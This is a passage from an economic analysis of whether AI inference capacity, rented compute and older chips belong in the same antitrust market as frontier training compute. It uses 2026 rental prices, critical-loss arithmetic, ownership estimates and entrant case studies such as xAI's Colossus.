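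The chips within each group have to communicate even more often. A frontier model is too large for one chip, so each chip in the group holds part of it, and the chips exchange partial results many times during a single step. That is one reason Nvidia puts 72 GPUs in a rack with very fast connections between them.

A finished model can usually answer requests from a single server or rack, so an inference fleet may have only modest connections between its machines. The owner may be able to rewire the racks for training in a few months if they are all in one building, but rewiring won't help if they are spread across ten cities.

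Many inference fleets already have the right network, though, because their owners built them for both jobs. The Chinese developer DeepSeek said in 2025 that it ran its models on all its inference servers during the day and moved some of them to research and training at night. It used 278 servers for inference at the peak and about 227 on average, which left an average of 51 servers, or about 410 GPUs, for other work. DeepSeek switched this capacity every day at almost no cost, but it was moving its own machines between its own jobs, and 410 GPUs are far too few for a frontier run.

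SpaceX, whose AI business develops the Grok models, had more trouble with a much larger site, for reasons that a count of its GPUs would not reveal. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the company ran into communication delays when it tried to connect Colossus 1, its data centre in Memphis, to two campuses more than 10 miles away. The site also had an ageing network and several generations of Nvidia chips, and in a shared training run the faster chips wait for the slower ones. SpaceX rented the site to Anthropic and used newer sites with uniform chips for Grok.

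### Training across several sites

Limited capacity to send data between sites is a bigger problem than distance. Google trained its first Gemini models across several data centres in 2023, and Microsoft has connected sites in Wisconsin and Georgia so that they can work on the same training job. These companies have enough fibre to send a great deal of data between sites. With 100 links in the earlier example, the exchange would take 0.4 seconds instead of 40. A company that rents accelerators in several cities from different owners is unlikely to have such connections.

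Another approach is to exchange results less often. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind published a method called DiLoCo, in which each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before combining it with the others. If the two sites in the example exchanged results every 100 steps, they would compute for 1,000 seconds and communicate for 40, so the chips would be busy about 96 percent of the time. The copies drift apart between exchanges, which can make training less effective. In the original experiments this did little harm, but the largest model tested had 400 million parameters, a tiny fraction of what a frontier model has.

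Multi-site training therefore mainly helps companies with several large, modern clusters, which they can combine when no single site has enough electricity. It helps owners of many small sites much less, although methods like DiLoCo may change this if they work as well at frontier scale.

### Reinforcement learning

A larger share of an inference fleet is useful in reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model attempts each task many times. Software grades the attempts, and a group of accelerators adjusts the model's parameters to make successful ones more likely. Generating the attempts is inference, which often takes most of the computing.

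Suppose a developer uses 8,000 accelerators to make attempts and 2,000 to adjust the model. Only the 2,000 need the fast network, because the other 8,000 send back text and occasionally receive a new copy of the model. A trillion-parameter model, at one byte per parameter, takes 20 seconds to arrive over the single link in the earlier example.

The start-up Prime Intellect demonstrated the idea in 2025 by training INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion parameters, on attempts that contributors' computers around the world generated. The company started from a model that Alibaba had already trained. Scattered accelerators can improve a good model, but the developer must first pretrain one or obtain one from someone else. Attempts also become less useful as the model diverges from the copy that generated them.

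A developer with a strong base model could use a fairly ordinary inference fleet for much of its remaining training, but that fleet would not be enough for a newcomer to pretrain a model. As developers spend more of their compute on reinforcement learning, more capacity becomes usable, but the leading developers also want more of it for themselves.

### Capacity that customers have already bought

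Copenhagen Economics' *Compute for Gen AI* (2025), commissioned by Amazon's cloud business, makes the case for a wide market in rented compute. It counts more than 100 providers and cites a survey in which 93 percent of AI developers and deployers used more than one source of compute. But it could not determine which providers were substitutes for particular kinds of work, and it acknowledges that pretraining needs more intensive computing than inference. A provider that rents out only a few hundred GPUs is not an option for frontier training, so the total number of providers does not show how many a frontier developer could choose from.

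Even providers with suitable clusters may have no capacity left to rent out. Amazon's cloud business said in October 2026 that it was sold out into 2028, according to Second Order by TKN's *Hyperscalers Stack* (2026). CoreWeave rents out large clusters that are well suited to training, but it still has $132.5 billion of contracts to fulfil, and only about 1.7 of its 4.6 gigawatts of contracted power are live, according to Sean's *CoreWeave's $132.5B backlog waits on 2.9 GW of power* (2026). It has the technical ability to supply a newcomer, but its next clusters already have customers.

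Cloud companies have good reasons to sell capacity this far ahead. SemiAnalysis explains that specialist clouds can borrow more cheaply against a long contract with a large customer. CoreWeave's interest costs are four times its operating income, so keeping clusters empty in case a newcomer wants one would be very expensive.

SemiAnalysis reports that AI developers dominate contracts of four to five years and often take 50 or 100 megawatts at a time. They have also renewed older contracts, which keeps the GPUs under those contracts from returning to the market. By March 2026, customers had booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. When SemiAnalysis asked providers for just 64 older GPUs, half had none left.

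The November amendment to Anthropic's stock-market listing filings lists $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). About half is due after 2030, and $70.7 billion in the year after September 2026. Much of this money is for data centres that do not exist yet, so it would be wrong to subtract the whole amount from today's capacity.

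Anthropic must spend at least $121.3 billion with Google, $110.0 billion with Amazon and $44.9 billion with Microsoft, whether or not it uses the capacity (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). It can leave these agreements only if the supplier seriously breaches them (Zinner, 2026, *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*). Anthropic also warns in its prospectus that these suppliers, which have their own AI products, could put their own needs first (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Since even one of their largest customers has this worry, a newcomer should not assume that a cloud company's captive accelerators are available.

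Customers do not always use all the capacity they have bought. Demand for inference falls at night, as DeepSeek's figures show, and a developer may reserve more than it needs. SemiAnalysis has heard of customers dividing up their clusters and subletting them. A developer that must pay for idle chips has a reason to do this, but it would probably hesitate to rent a large cluster to a company trying to catch up with it. Idle hours scattered through the week are also of little use for pretraining, which needs the same chips continuously.

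The agreements between Anthropic and SpaceX are much looser. SpaceX said in its filing, quoted by Willison (2026), that it could use its compute for Grok and also rent some of it out. Zinner reports that Anthropic's spending will reach about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the compute, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. After initial periods that end in January and March 2027, either company can cancel with 90 days' notice. At $10 to $12 per GPU-hour, $3.1 billion a month would rent roughly 360,000 to 430,000 GPUs. SpaceX could take all of them back within about six months and use at least the newer ones for training.

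An analyst needs to know when each provider's contracts end as well as how many accelerators it has. A cluster whose contract ends in 60 days could restrain today's sellers, but an identical one under contract until 2031 could do so only if the customer is free and willing to sublet it.

### Rental prices in 2026

If a lot of free capacity could switch, a large rise in rents should bring it onto the market. Rents rose sharply for most of 2026, as the table shows. Its figures come from SemiAnalysis' survey of one-year contracts, an index cited by the investor Tunguz, and two 2026 EconoTimes articles, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* and *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%*. The H100 is an older Nvidia GPU, and the B200 is from the later Blackwell generation.

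| Date | GPU | Dollars per GPU-hour | Measure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | H100 | 1.70 | One-year contracts | SemiAnalysis |
| March 2026 | H100 | 2.35 | One-year contracts | SemiAnalysis |
| Mid-October 2026 | H100 | 2.74 | Transactions with specialist clouds | EconoTimes |
| Early March 2026 | B200 | 2.31 | Ornn rental index | Tunguz |
| Late April 2026 | B200 | 4.95 | Ornn rental index | Tunguz |
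| November 28, 2026 | B200 | 9.52 | Implied rental price | EconoTimes |

The measures differ, so the long-run changes are approximate, but the increase for B200s is many times the 5 to 10 percent price rise used in the hypothetical monopolist test. Scott (2026) reported that the specialist cloud company Nebius raised its on-demand rates for four Nvidia GPUs by 17 to 21 percent on October 1. Copenhagen Economics had cited falling prices as a sign of competition, noting that some GPU rents dropped from $8 an hour in 2023 to less than $2 in 2024, but its research ended in June 2025, before the trend reversed.

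Rents could have risen even if many suppliers switched, because demand was also growing very fast. But any switching that occurred was too small to prevent the increases, and many providers had nothing left to rent. That is fairly strong evidence against a large pool of idle, easily switched accelerators in the first ten months of 2026.

Older chips did little to relieve the shortage of new ones. Between October 2024 and November 2026, the median advertised price of the newest group of GPUs rose from $2.12 to $5.45 an hour, while that of the oldest group fell from $1.77 to $1.06, according to Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (2026). If customers could easily have used the oldest chips instead, prices for those chips should have risen too. The providers and models in the sample changed over the period, so the exact figures are less reliable than the difference in direction. H100s belong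 to a middle group, and SemiAnalysis says they can still be the best value for some training.

Rents began to fall in mid-October for the B300, a newer Blackwell GPU, and in early November for the B200. Parekh reported that by late November the Ornn index had fallen 24 percent for the B300 and about 9 percent for the B200. SpaceX had also cut its price for small clusters of Blackwell GPUs from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12. Anthropic chose not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, an improved version of the H100, and SpaceX offered them to new tenants for early 2027 at about $5 an hour each. Renting them all at that rate would cost $6 million a day, or $540 million for 90 days. At least one large block of accelerators was therefore becoming available at a price a well-funded newcomer could afford.

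Rental prices weakly support treating large clusters as a separate market for now. Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, said that deployments of about 5,000 GPUs or fewer were getting cheaper while some tightly connected clusters were getting much more expensive, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX's Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026). These opposite movements suggest separate markets for training and inference, since owners who could easily turn small deployments into large clusters would do so until the prices moved together. But Parekh reports that small clusters had been more expensive than what large customers such as Anthropic and Google paid, so the fall in small-cluster prices brought the two closer together. Musk was also describing only one company's prices.

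### Electricity and new construction

The largest cloud companies are spending heavily to end the shortage. For 2026, Amazon plans about $220 billion of capital spending, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). Together they plan to spend up to $740 billion, compared with about $410 billion in 2025. Amazon, Microsoft and Google were still short of cloud capacity in the third quarter, according to *AWS vs Azure vs Google Cloud* (Sean, 2026).

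This spending will produce a lot of capacity, but very little of it counts as switching. A company that orders chips, builds a data centre and waits for power is expanding, even if it already owns other data centres. The wait for power can be long. CoreWeave has contracts for another 2.9 gigawatts that are not yet live, and a new site may need a grid connection, a substation and transformers before it can run any chips. Some developers install gas turbines to avoid waiting for the grid, but SemiAnalysis reports that the AI boom has also made turbines scarcer and more expensive.

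Supply may be much easier to find in 2027. JPMorgan estimated in June that shipments of new AI chips would grow from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027, according to The Information, as quoted by Parekh. New US rules also stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in South-East Asian data centres, so more chips may go to the United States. If contracts also become shorter, more providers could have suitable clusters available to rent.

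In late 2026, accelerators used for inference are partial substitutes at best. A fleet with a fast network and uniform chips can move to training within days, while a scattered fleet is useful mainly for reinforcement learning. Most suppliers have no large, suitable cluster free, so the European conditions for widening the market are not met. Under the American method, an official could still count particular clusters that are becoming available, such as the 50,000 H200s. The much larger fleet that SpaceX rents to Anthropic could also switch, but SpaceX might well take it back for Grok instead of renting it to a newcomer.

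## Calculating market shares once switchable capacity is counted

The leaders' market share is their capacity divided by total capacity, including any outside capacity the analyst has decided could switch. A careless decision about what to include in that total can halve the calculated share.

### A worked example

Suppose, using invented figures, that the leading developers hold 70 of the 100 units of capacity ready for frontier training, or 70 percent. Other companies have another 100 units, mostly in inference fleets, that engineers could in principle convert. If the analyst counts all of those units too, the leaders hold 70 of 200, or 35 percent.

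The analyst then checks the 100 outside units. Contracts or the owners' own needs tie up 60. Another 25 are in scattered sites without a suitable network, and under the legal test, 10 would take too long or cost too much to convert. That leaves 5 units to add to the market, so the leaders hold 70 of 105 units, or about 67 percent.

On these facts, an authority applying the European conditions would keep the market narrow and report a share of 70 percent. An American official who counted the owners of the 5 units as rapid entrants would report 67 percent. These shares are close, and the share falls to 35 percent only if every convertible unit is counted as already switched.

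To bring the leaders below half, the analyst would have to find more than 40 suitable units controlled by other firms. If the leaders controlled 60 of the 100 convertible units, adding all 100 would lower their share only from 70 percent to 65 percent (130 of 200). Widening the market for wafers hardly changes TSMC's position for the same reason.

How much switchable capacity is counted could decide a merger case. Suppose the three leading firms have 30, 25 and 15 units in a market of 100, and the two smaller ones want to merge. The US agencies presume harm if a merged firm would have more than 30 percent of the market and the deal would make the market noticeably more concentrated. The merged firm would have 40 percent if no switchable capacity is counted, 38 percent if only the 5 free units are counted and 20 percent if all 100 switchable units are counted.

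### Critical loss

Economists often calculate the critical loss to judge whether outside capacity could defeat a price rise, which a market share does not show. The critical loss is the share of sales that producers would have to lose for the rise to be unprofitable. Harris, in *Recent Observations About Critical Loss Analysis*, derives the idea from the American definition of a market as the smallest group of producers that would raise the price if they acted as one firm.

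Let *m* be the seller's margin, meaning the price minus the cost of supplying one more unit, as a fraction of the price. Let *t* be the price rise, also as a fraction of the price, and *L* the share of sales lost. Before the rise, the seller earns *m* per unit. Afterwards it earns *m + t* on the fraction *1 − L* of those units that it still sells. Profit is unchanged when *(m + t)(1 − L) = m*, which gives *L = t/(t + m)*.

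With a 5 percent price rise and a 70 percent margin, the critical loss is 0.05/0.75, or 6.7 percent. With a 25 percent margin, it is 0.05/0.30, or 16.7 percent. A seller with a high margin loses more profit on each lost sale, so fewer lost sales cancel the gain from the higher price.

Suppose one firm controlled all 100 training-ready units in the example, at a 70 percent margin. If customers kept buying the same total amount, outsiders would have to take more than 6.7 units of sales to make a 5 percent price rise unprofitable, so the 5 free units would not be enough. If customers also cut their purchases by 2 units, the firm would lose 7 units, just enough to make the rise unprofitable. At a 25 percent margin, with the same cut in purchases, outsiders would need to supply more than 14.7 units.

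This arithmetic gives advocates of a wide market a fairly good argument, because only about one in fifteen of the convertible units would have to move. But if 7 units did move, the leaders would still hold 70 of 107 units, or 65 percent. An analyst who added all 100 convertible units because the price rise failed would be counting 93 that had not moved.

A shortage raises the amount of outside supply needed to make a price rise unprofitable, because the monopolist can replace a lost customer with one who was waiting. Suppose the monopolist has 100 units and customers would still want 117 after the price rise. Outsiders could supply 17 units before the monopolist lost any sales. If the monopolist's margin is 70 percent, they would need to supply nearly 24 to make the rise unprofitable.

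High margins also suggest that few customers would leave. Coate, Ulrick and Yun (2022), in *Critical loss in market definition*, describe two versions of the analysis. Harris and Simons introduced the original, which is based on the market as a whole. O'Brien and Wickelgren, and Katz and Shapiro, later started from the individual firm and used its margin to draw conclusions about its customers.

If a firm with a 70 percent margin could win many customers by cutting its price slightly, it would probably have done so. In the standard model of a profit-maximising firm, the percentage of sales lost for each 1 percent price rise is one divided by the margin, or about 1.43 here. A 5 percent rise would therefore lose the firm about 7.1 percent of its sales. If a fifth of those sales went to other firms in the candidate market, a hypothetical monopolist would keep them. It would lose only 5.7 percent,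 less than the critical loss of 6.7 percent, so the price rise would be profitable.

The sales a firm would lose by raising its price already include any that owners of converted capacity would win. A margin that stays at 70 percent for years is therefore some evidence that outsiders cannot switch easily. Defenders of the original method reply that the margin is weaker evidence if customers react more strongly to a price rise than to a price cut. That is possible, but economic theory gives no general reason to expect it, so a company that makes this argument should have evidence about its own customers.

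Differences between customers can also make a 5 percent test misleading, because a small price rise can be unprofitable even when a much larger one would be profitable. Suppose a seller charges $100 for something that costs it $30, and ten of its 100 customers can run their software on any chip. If those ten leave after a 5 percent rise, profit falls from $7,000 to $6,750. But if the other 90 depend on the seller's software and would pay $150, a 50 percent rise would increase profit to $10,800.

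Switchable capacity can also make a price rise easier for the monopolist. Scheffman (2003) gives the example of cruise ships. An extra passenger on a scheduled sailing costs almost nothing, so the margin is close to 100 percent and the critical loss for a 5 percent price rise is only about 4.8 percent. The evidence suggested that each 1 percent rise would lose at least 2 percent of passengers, so an across-the-board increase would be unprofitable. But a cruise line can also move a ship to another region, in which case it loses only the difference between the two regions' margins, after allowing for the extra ship's effect on prices there.

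The same reasoning applies to a cloud company that moves accelerators from training back to inference. Suppose each unit earns $70 on a $100 price in training and would earn $60 in inference. Losing a training customer then costs the company $10 per unit, so the critical loss from a 5 percent price rise is 5/(5 + 10), or 33 percent. A large owner therefore loses less when training customers leave if its accelerators are easy to move in both directions.

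### The cellophane fallacy and Nvidia's margins

In 1956 the US Supreme Court decided that the chemical company du Pont had not monopolized cellophane. Du Pont made almost three quarters of the cellophane sold in the United States. But the Court placed cellophane in a market with other flexible wrapping materials, partly because buyers seemed ready to switch to them if cellophane's price rose slightly. Cellophane had less than a fifth of sales in that market.

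Critics replied that a monopolist's buyers are usually ready to switch, because a monopolist keeps raising its price until another increase would lose too many sales. The table illustrates the cellophane fallacy with invented figures for one product. Each $1 price increase reduces demand by the same amount, and each extra unit costs $30 to supply.

| | Competitive price, $40 | Monopoly price, $100 |
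|---|---|---|
| Margin | 25% | 70% |
| Critical loss from a 5% rise | 16.7% | 6.7% |
| Sales actually lost | 1.5% | 7.1% |
| Is the rise profitable? | Yes | No |
| Apparent market | This product alone | Something wider |

Both columns have the same customers and substitutes. An analyst who starts from $100 would conclude that the substitutes restrain the seller, even though they haven't kept it from charging two and a half times the competitive price.

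Nvidia reported a gross margin of 74.8 percent for the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026. At that margin, the critical loss for a 5 percent price rise is 6.3 percent, meaning the rise is unprofitable if Nvidia loses more than that share of its sales. If Nvidia already charges the price that maximises its profit, the same margin implies that it would lose about 6.7 percent, so the rise would be slightly unprofitable. A survey in which customers said they would move 7 percent of their purchases to Google's TPUs would therefore not show that TPUs keep Nvidia's prices near the competitive level.

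Gross margin only approximates the margin in the formula. It covers all of Nvidia's products, though data-centre products bring in 93 percent of revenue, and it leaves out research and other operating expenses. Current research spending, including the cost of designing chips, explains little of the gap between price and cost, because Nvidia's operating expenses came to only 8 percent of revenue and left an operating margin of 67 percent. Investors may also expect a reward for earlier risks, which could explain some of the gap.

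Scarcity complicates the inference, because a price can be far above cost even if nobody holds back supply. When factories can make only a fixed number of accelerators, buyers bid up the price until some drop out, which could happen even with many sellers. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, found that demand for tokens, the pieces of text that models process and produce, appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. Nvidia has also been trying to obtain more parts. Its supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Nvidia therefore does not appear to be restricting output, though its commitments may leave less supply for its rivals.

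Scarcity alone does not explain why so much of the profit goes to Nvidia, because TSMC and the memory makers own the scarce factories. If several designers had equally attractive accelerators, they would bid against one another for wafers and memory until the suppliers received most of the profit. TSMC says that it does not charge all it could, so part of Nvidia's margin may come from getting a large allocation of wafers at a moderate price. The rest probably reflects customers' preference for Nvidia's chips and software, which is closer to market power.

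Nvidia expects its gross margin to fall to between 71 and 72 percent next quarter, according to secwatch.observer. Higher component costs could explain the fall as easily as stronger competition could. Even at that margin, the critical loss would be only about 6.5 percent.

The fallacy matters most when an authority suspects that a company already has market power. In a merger case, officials usually want to know whether the deal would reduce competition from its current level, so today's price is often the right starting point. The fallacy also makes markets look too broad, never too narrow, so if customers would accept another 5 percent rise even at Nvidia's present prices, an analyst can safely define a narrow market.

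### Who owns accelerators and who uses them

The best public estimates of accelerator ownership come from Epoch AI and run to the end of 2025. They measure computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would match it. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute then, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google had the most, with about 5 million H100-equivalents, or a quarter of the world's total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Chinese companies had just over 5 percent, not counting smuggled chips.

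The table compares this wide definition with a narrow one that counts only Nvidia's data-centre products. The narrow figures, from Epoch AI's *Methodology*, are shares of purchases in 2025, not of everything the companies own. Figures for individual companies are approximate.

| Owner | Wide: all AI accelerators, end of 2025 | Narrow: purchases from Nvidia, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 25% | 9% |
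| Microsoft | 17% | 21% |
| Amazon | 12% | 9% |
| Meta | 11% | 13% |
| Oracle | 5% | 7–8% |
| All five | 71% | Over 55% |

In a market limited to GPUs, Google falls from first place among owners of AI compute to a tie for third, because TPUs provide almost 4 million of its H100-equivalents. Nvidia's share as a seller would be much higher in that market, where AMD is its main rival, than in one that includes TPUs. Even with all of Google's captive TPUs included, Nvidia's chips provide over 60 percent of all AI compute, according to Emberson in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*.

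Ownership is a poor measure of the leading developers' compute, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute each of five developers used in December 2025 for research, training and inference together. The table gives each developer's share of the five's combined compute and of the world total. The world total is 16 million H100-equivalents, the reference estimate of operating capacity in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

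| Developer | Compute used, millions of H100-equivalents | Narrow: share of the five | Wide: share of world capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 28% | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 26% | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 19% | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 16% | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 10% | 4% |

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have a combined share of 74 percent under the narrow definition and 28 percent under the wide one. The gap resembles the one in the invented example, and again most of it comes from capacity that has not switched. The world total includes chips used to select advertisements, run other companies' models and serve ordinary cloud customers.

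About 9.9 million H100-equivalents were outside the five developers. The three leaders' share would have fallen to half only if about 2.9 million of these, or nearly 30 percent, had been free and suitable for frontier training. If only 5 percent had been, the leaders would have held 68 percent of the market. Adding 50,000 H200s, the number Anthropic recently gave up, would have lowered their share by about half a percentage point. The evidence on contracts and networks suggests that the realistic share is much closer to the narrow figure than to the wide one.

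These shares are rough. Epoch AI gives a 90 percent range of 1.25 million to 2.19 million for OpenAI, which would put its narrow share between 22 and 33 percent if the other estimates were exact. The narrow total also overstates training capacity, because OpenAI used about half its compute in 2025 for inference.

The industry has grown a lot since then. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang 2026) reports that the sites tracked by Epoch AI had about 12 million H100-equivalents in July 2026, or roughly 27 percent of deployed AI compute. That implies a world total of around 44 million, though some of the tracked sites were still under construction. In May, Epoch AI expected OpenAI and Anthropic to grow faster than the industry. They had perhaps 15 to 20 percent of operating capacity at the end of 2025. If they quadrupled their compute in 2026 while the world total tripled, they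 would finish the year with 20 to 27 percent. So the wide share is probably rising too.

### Common counting errors

An analyst can easily count the same wafer several times. Suppose TSMC could move 10,000 wafers from phone chips to accelerators, enough for about 300,000 finished units, and AMD, Google and Amazon could each use all of those wafers. Adding the three companies' potential output gives about 900,000 accelerators, although TSMC can make only about 300,000. The analyst should assign each wafer to one designer, or calculate a separate scenario for each allocation, and in either case subtract the wafers from the supply of phone chips.

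Rented accelerators can also be counted more than once. Anthropic rents SpaceX's Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents. A table of owners would list these under SpaceX and a table of users would list them under Anthropic, and someone might count them a third time as capacity that SpaceX could take back. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) avoids this by counting clusters under their owner or operator, not their tenant. It also separates GPUs that are deployed, being installed or only announced. This matters because vendors had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but only 12 million to 16 million may have been running.

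Committed capacity is often counted as free because a company's total capacity is easier to find than its contracts. Epoch AI reports that about half of Google's AI compute goes to its cloud business, but that half includes business customers' use of Google's own Gemini models as well as chips rented to outsiders. The analyst has to treat every company's committed capacity the same way, including the leaders'. It should be excluded when measuring how much a newcomer could rent. When measuring who controls capacity today, it should be included and assigned to whoever has the right to use it.

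Counting chips without adjusting for performance can distort market shares even without double counting. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, roughly 65 percent more than in the second, but their combined computing power doubled to the equivalent of 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. An analyst who counted each TPU as one H100 would have missed 60 percent of that capacity.

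H100-equivalents are an imperfect measure of capacity because they ignore memory and networks. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that the unit compares chips' peak speeds at 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision calculation common in AI. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. For frontier training, the analyst should also discount chips in scattered sites or leave them out.

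## How long a rival would need to train a frontier model

A newcomer with enough suitable accelerators still faces months of experiments, then a long training run that might fail. The companies that have come near the frontier took between ten months and almost four years to get there, and several of them have since fallen behind.

### The order of the steps

An entrant has to raise money, obtain accelerators, find a site with power, start up the cluster, gather data and staff, run experiments, pretrain the model, train it further, and then test and release it. Some of these steps can overlap. Researchers can prepare data and try out ideas on a few hundred rented GPUs while builders fit out the site. But pretraining needs the whole cluster and the results of the experiments, which determine the model's size, its data mix and the settings that keep training stable. Later training starts from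 the pretrained model, and the last safety tests need the finished model.

The total time is the length of the longest chain of steps that must be done in order. If a company spends 18 months building a site and runs 12 months of experiments at the same time, faster experiments won't finish the model any sooner. If it instead rents a cluster that will be ready in three months, the experiments determine how soon the model is finished.

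Estimates of entry time often leave out the time needed for experiments. An idea that helps a small model may fail in a large one, so developers train a series of increasingly large models and extrapolate from them. People who have done this before know which tests they can skip, which is one reason developers pay so much for experienced staff.

### What a frontier run costs

The leading developers no longer publish how much compute they use to train a model, so outsiders have to estimate it. Epoch AI estimated that training SpaceX's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and cost about $490 million.

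For late 2026, suppose a developer trains on 200,000 of Nvidia's B200 GPUs for 100 days. Each can do at most 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, and a large run might achieve 40 percent of that. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so the run performs

200,000 × 2.25 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁷ operations,

or about three times Grok 4's total. It takes 480 million GPU-hours, which would cost $2.4 billion at $5 an hour and $4.8 billion at $10. The leaders may well use more. The compute behind the largest models has historically grown four- to fivefold a year, which would put a run at about 4 × 10²⁷ operations by December 2026 and its cost, at the higher price, at about $12 billion.

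Outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs last three to four months (gw, 2026, *gw's Shortform*). A developer could use fewer chips for longer, but during a year-long run its rivals would adopt better chips and methods, and the model might be out of date by its release.

The final training run is only part of the cost of developing a model. The DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report gives 2.788 million GPU-hours for training V3, which was released in December 2024, or $5.6 million at an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour. Many people took this as the cost of developing the model, although the report states that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments. Pretraining took 2.664 million of the GPU-hours on 2,048 GPUs, or about 54 days.

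V3's training run was also small by today's standards. A common rule of thumb is that pretraining takes six operations per parameter for each token of text. V3 used 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly one five-hundredth of the B200 run.

A leading developer can spend more on research than on its final training runs. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and training in 2024, and that most of it went to experiments. If an entrant's final run took a quarter of its compute budget, a $2.4 billion run would mean spending $9.6 billion on compute, plus salaries and data.

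Buying the accelerators costs more at first than renting them. *Musk and Colossus* (Heffernan, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate of $48.7 billion for SpaceX's Memphis campus, which has 670,000 accelerators. That is about $73,000 per accelerator, including its share of the site, so 200,000 would cost about $14.5 billion. The owner would still have the machines after the training run, whereas a tenant would have to pay again for the next run.

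### xAI and the 122 days

Elon Musk launched xAI, now SpaceX's AI business, in July 2023, and it raised $6 billion in May 2024 (Michigan Public, 2024). Its first Memphis cluster, Colossus, is the usual example of how fast an entrant can build, because Musk said xAI finished it in 122 days.

Musk gave two dates for when the cluster began running. On July 22, 2024, in a post quoted by Converge Digest, he announced that training had begun at Memphis and described a cluster of 100,000 H100s. In early September, in a post quoted by Fortune (2024), he said that xAI had brought the 100,000-GPU cluster online that weekend, 122 days after starting work, which puts the start of work around May 1. But Fortune reported that xAI selected the site only in June, so the 122 days probably include some earlier planning.

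xAI's cluster could not have run at full size in July. Tom's Hardware calculated that mobile generators and the grid supplied about 43 megawatts on July 23, enough for about 32,000 GPUs. All 100,000 GPUs needed about 155 megawatts. xAI could have added generators by September, but Tom's Hardware later reported that xAI did not get its 150-megawatt grid connection until 2025.

Nvidia, which helped build Colossus and sold xAI the chips, also gives the figure of 122 days, and adds that training began 19 days after the first rack arrived. It is believable that fitting out a building and connecting the machines took 122 days. xAI did not have to build one, because it used an abandoned Electrolux factory, according to Research & Development World. The company also already had experience from training Grok 2 on a much smaller cluster.

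xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025, seven months after training began at Memphis and 19 months after the company's launch. The model took first place in Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on users' votes between anonymous answers. In July 2025 Grok 4 led the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, an independent tester. The famous construction project therefore took up only about a fifth of the time from launch to a leading model.

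xAI has kept building quickly. It started a second site, Colossus 2, in March 2025, and in six months built about as much as Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI had in 15, according to Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025), in *xAI's Colossus 2*. It avoided waiting for the grid by installing portable gas turbines, and in April the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued over what it called an unpermitted power plant, as Scientific American reported.

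xAI's models have not kept up with its rapid construction of computing capacity. Musk had planned to release Grok 5 in the first quarter of 2026, but it had not appeared by December 7, according to 凤凰网's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026). On November 10 Musk conceded that Grok 4.8 was not as good as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, but predicted that Grok 5 would surpass it in perhaps two or three months. The team had spent six to eight months rewriting its software for training and running models. Anthropic is renting some of xAI's capacity.

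### Companies that already had the machines

Meta, Microsoft and Amazon already had money, data centres and engineers when they began training frontier models, so their histories show how much time those resources save an entrant.

Meta came close to the frontier fairly quickly. It released its first Llama model in February 2023 and Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024 (Lambert 2026, *Open Language Models*). *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka 2026) puts Llama 3.1 405B only 71 days behind the best publicly available proprietary model at release. Meta trained it for 30.8 million GPU-hours on up to about 16,000 H100s, which takes at least 78 days. Llama 4 disappointed many users in April 2025, and Meta then reorganised its work under a new group, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and paid about $14 billion for a stake in the data company Scale AI.

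Microsoft hired Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, to lead a new AI division in March 2024. In August 2025 it released a preview of MAI-1, which entered Chatbot Arena in 13th place. Microsoft had trained the model on about 15,000 H100s. It had far more chips than that, so chips were probably not the main obstacle. Microsoft had little reason to hurry, because it was supplying OpenAI with enough compute to train models and could sell OpenAI's products. The companies' agreement also restricted Microsoft's pursuit of artificial general intelligence until October 2025.

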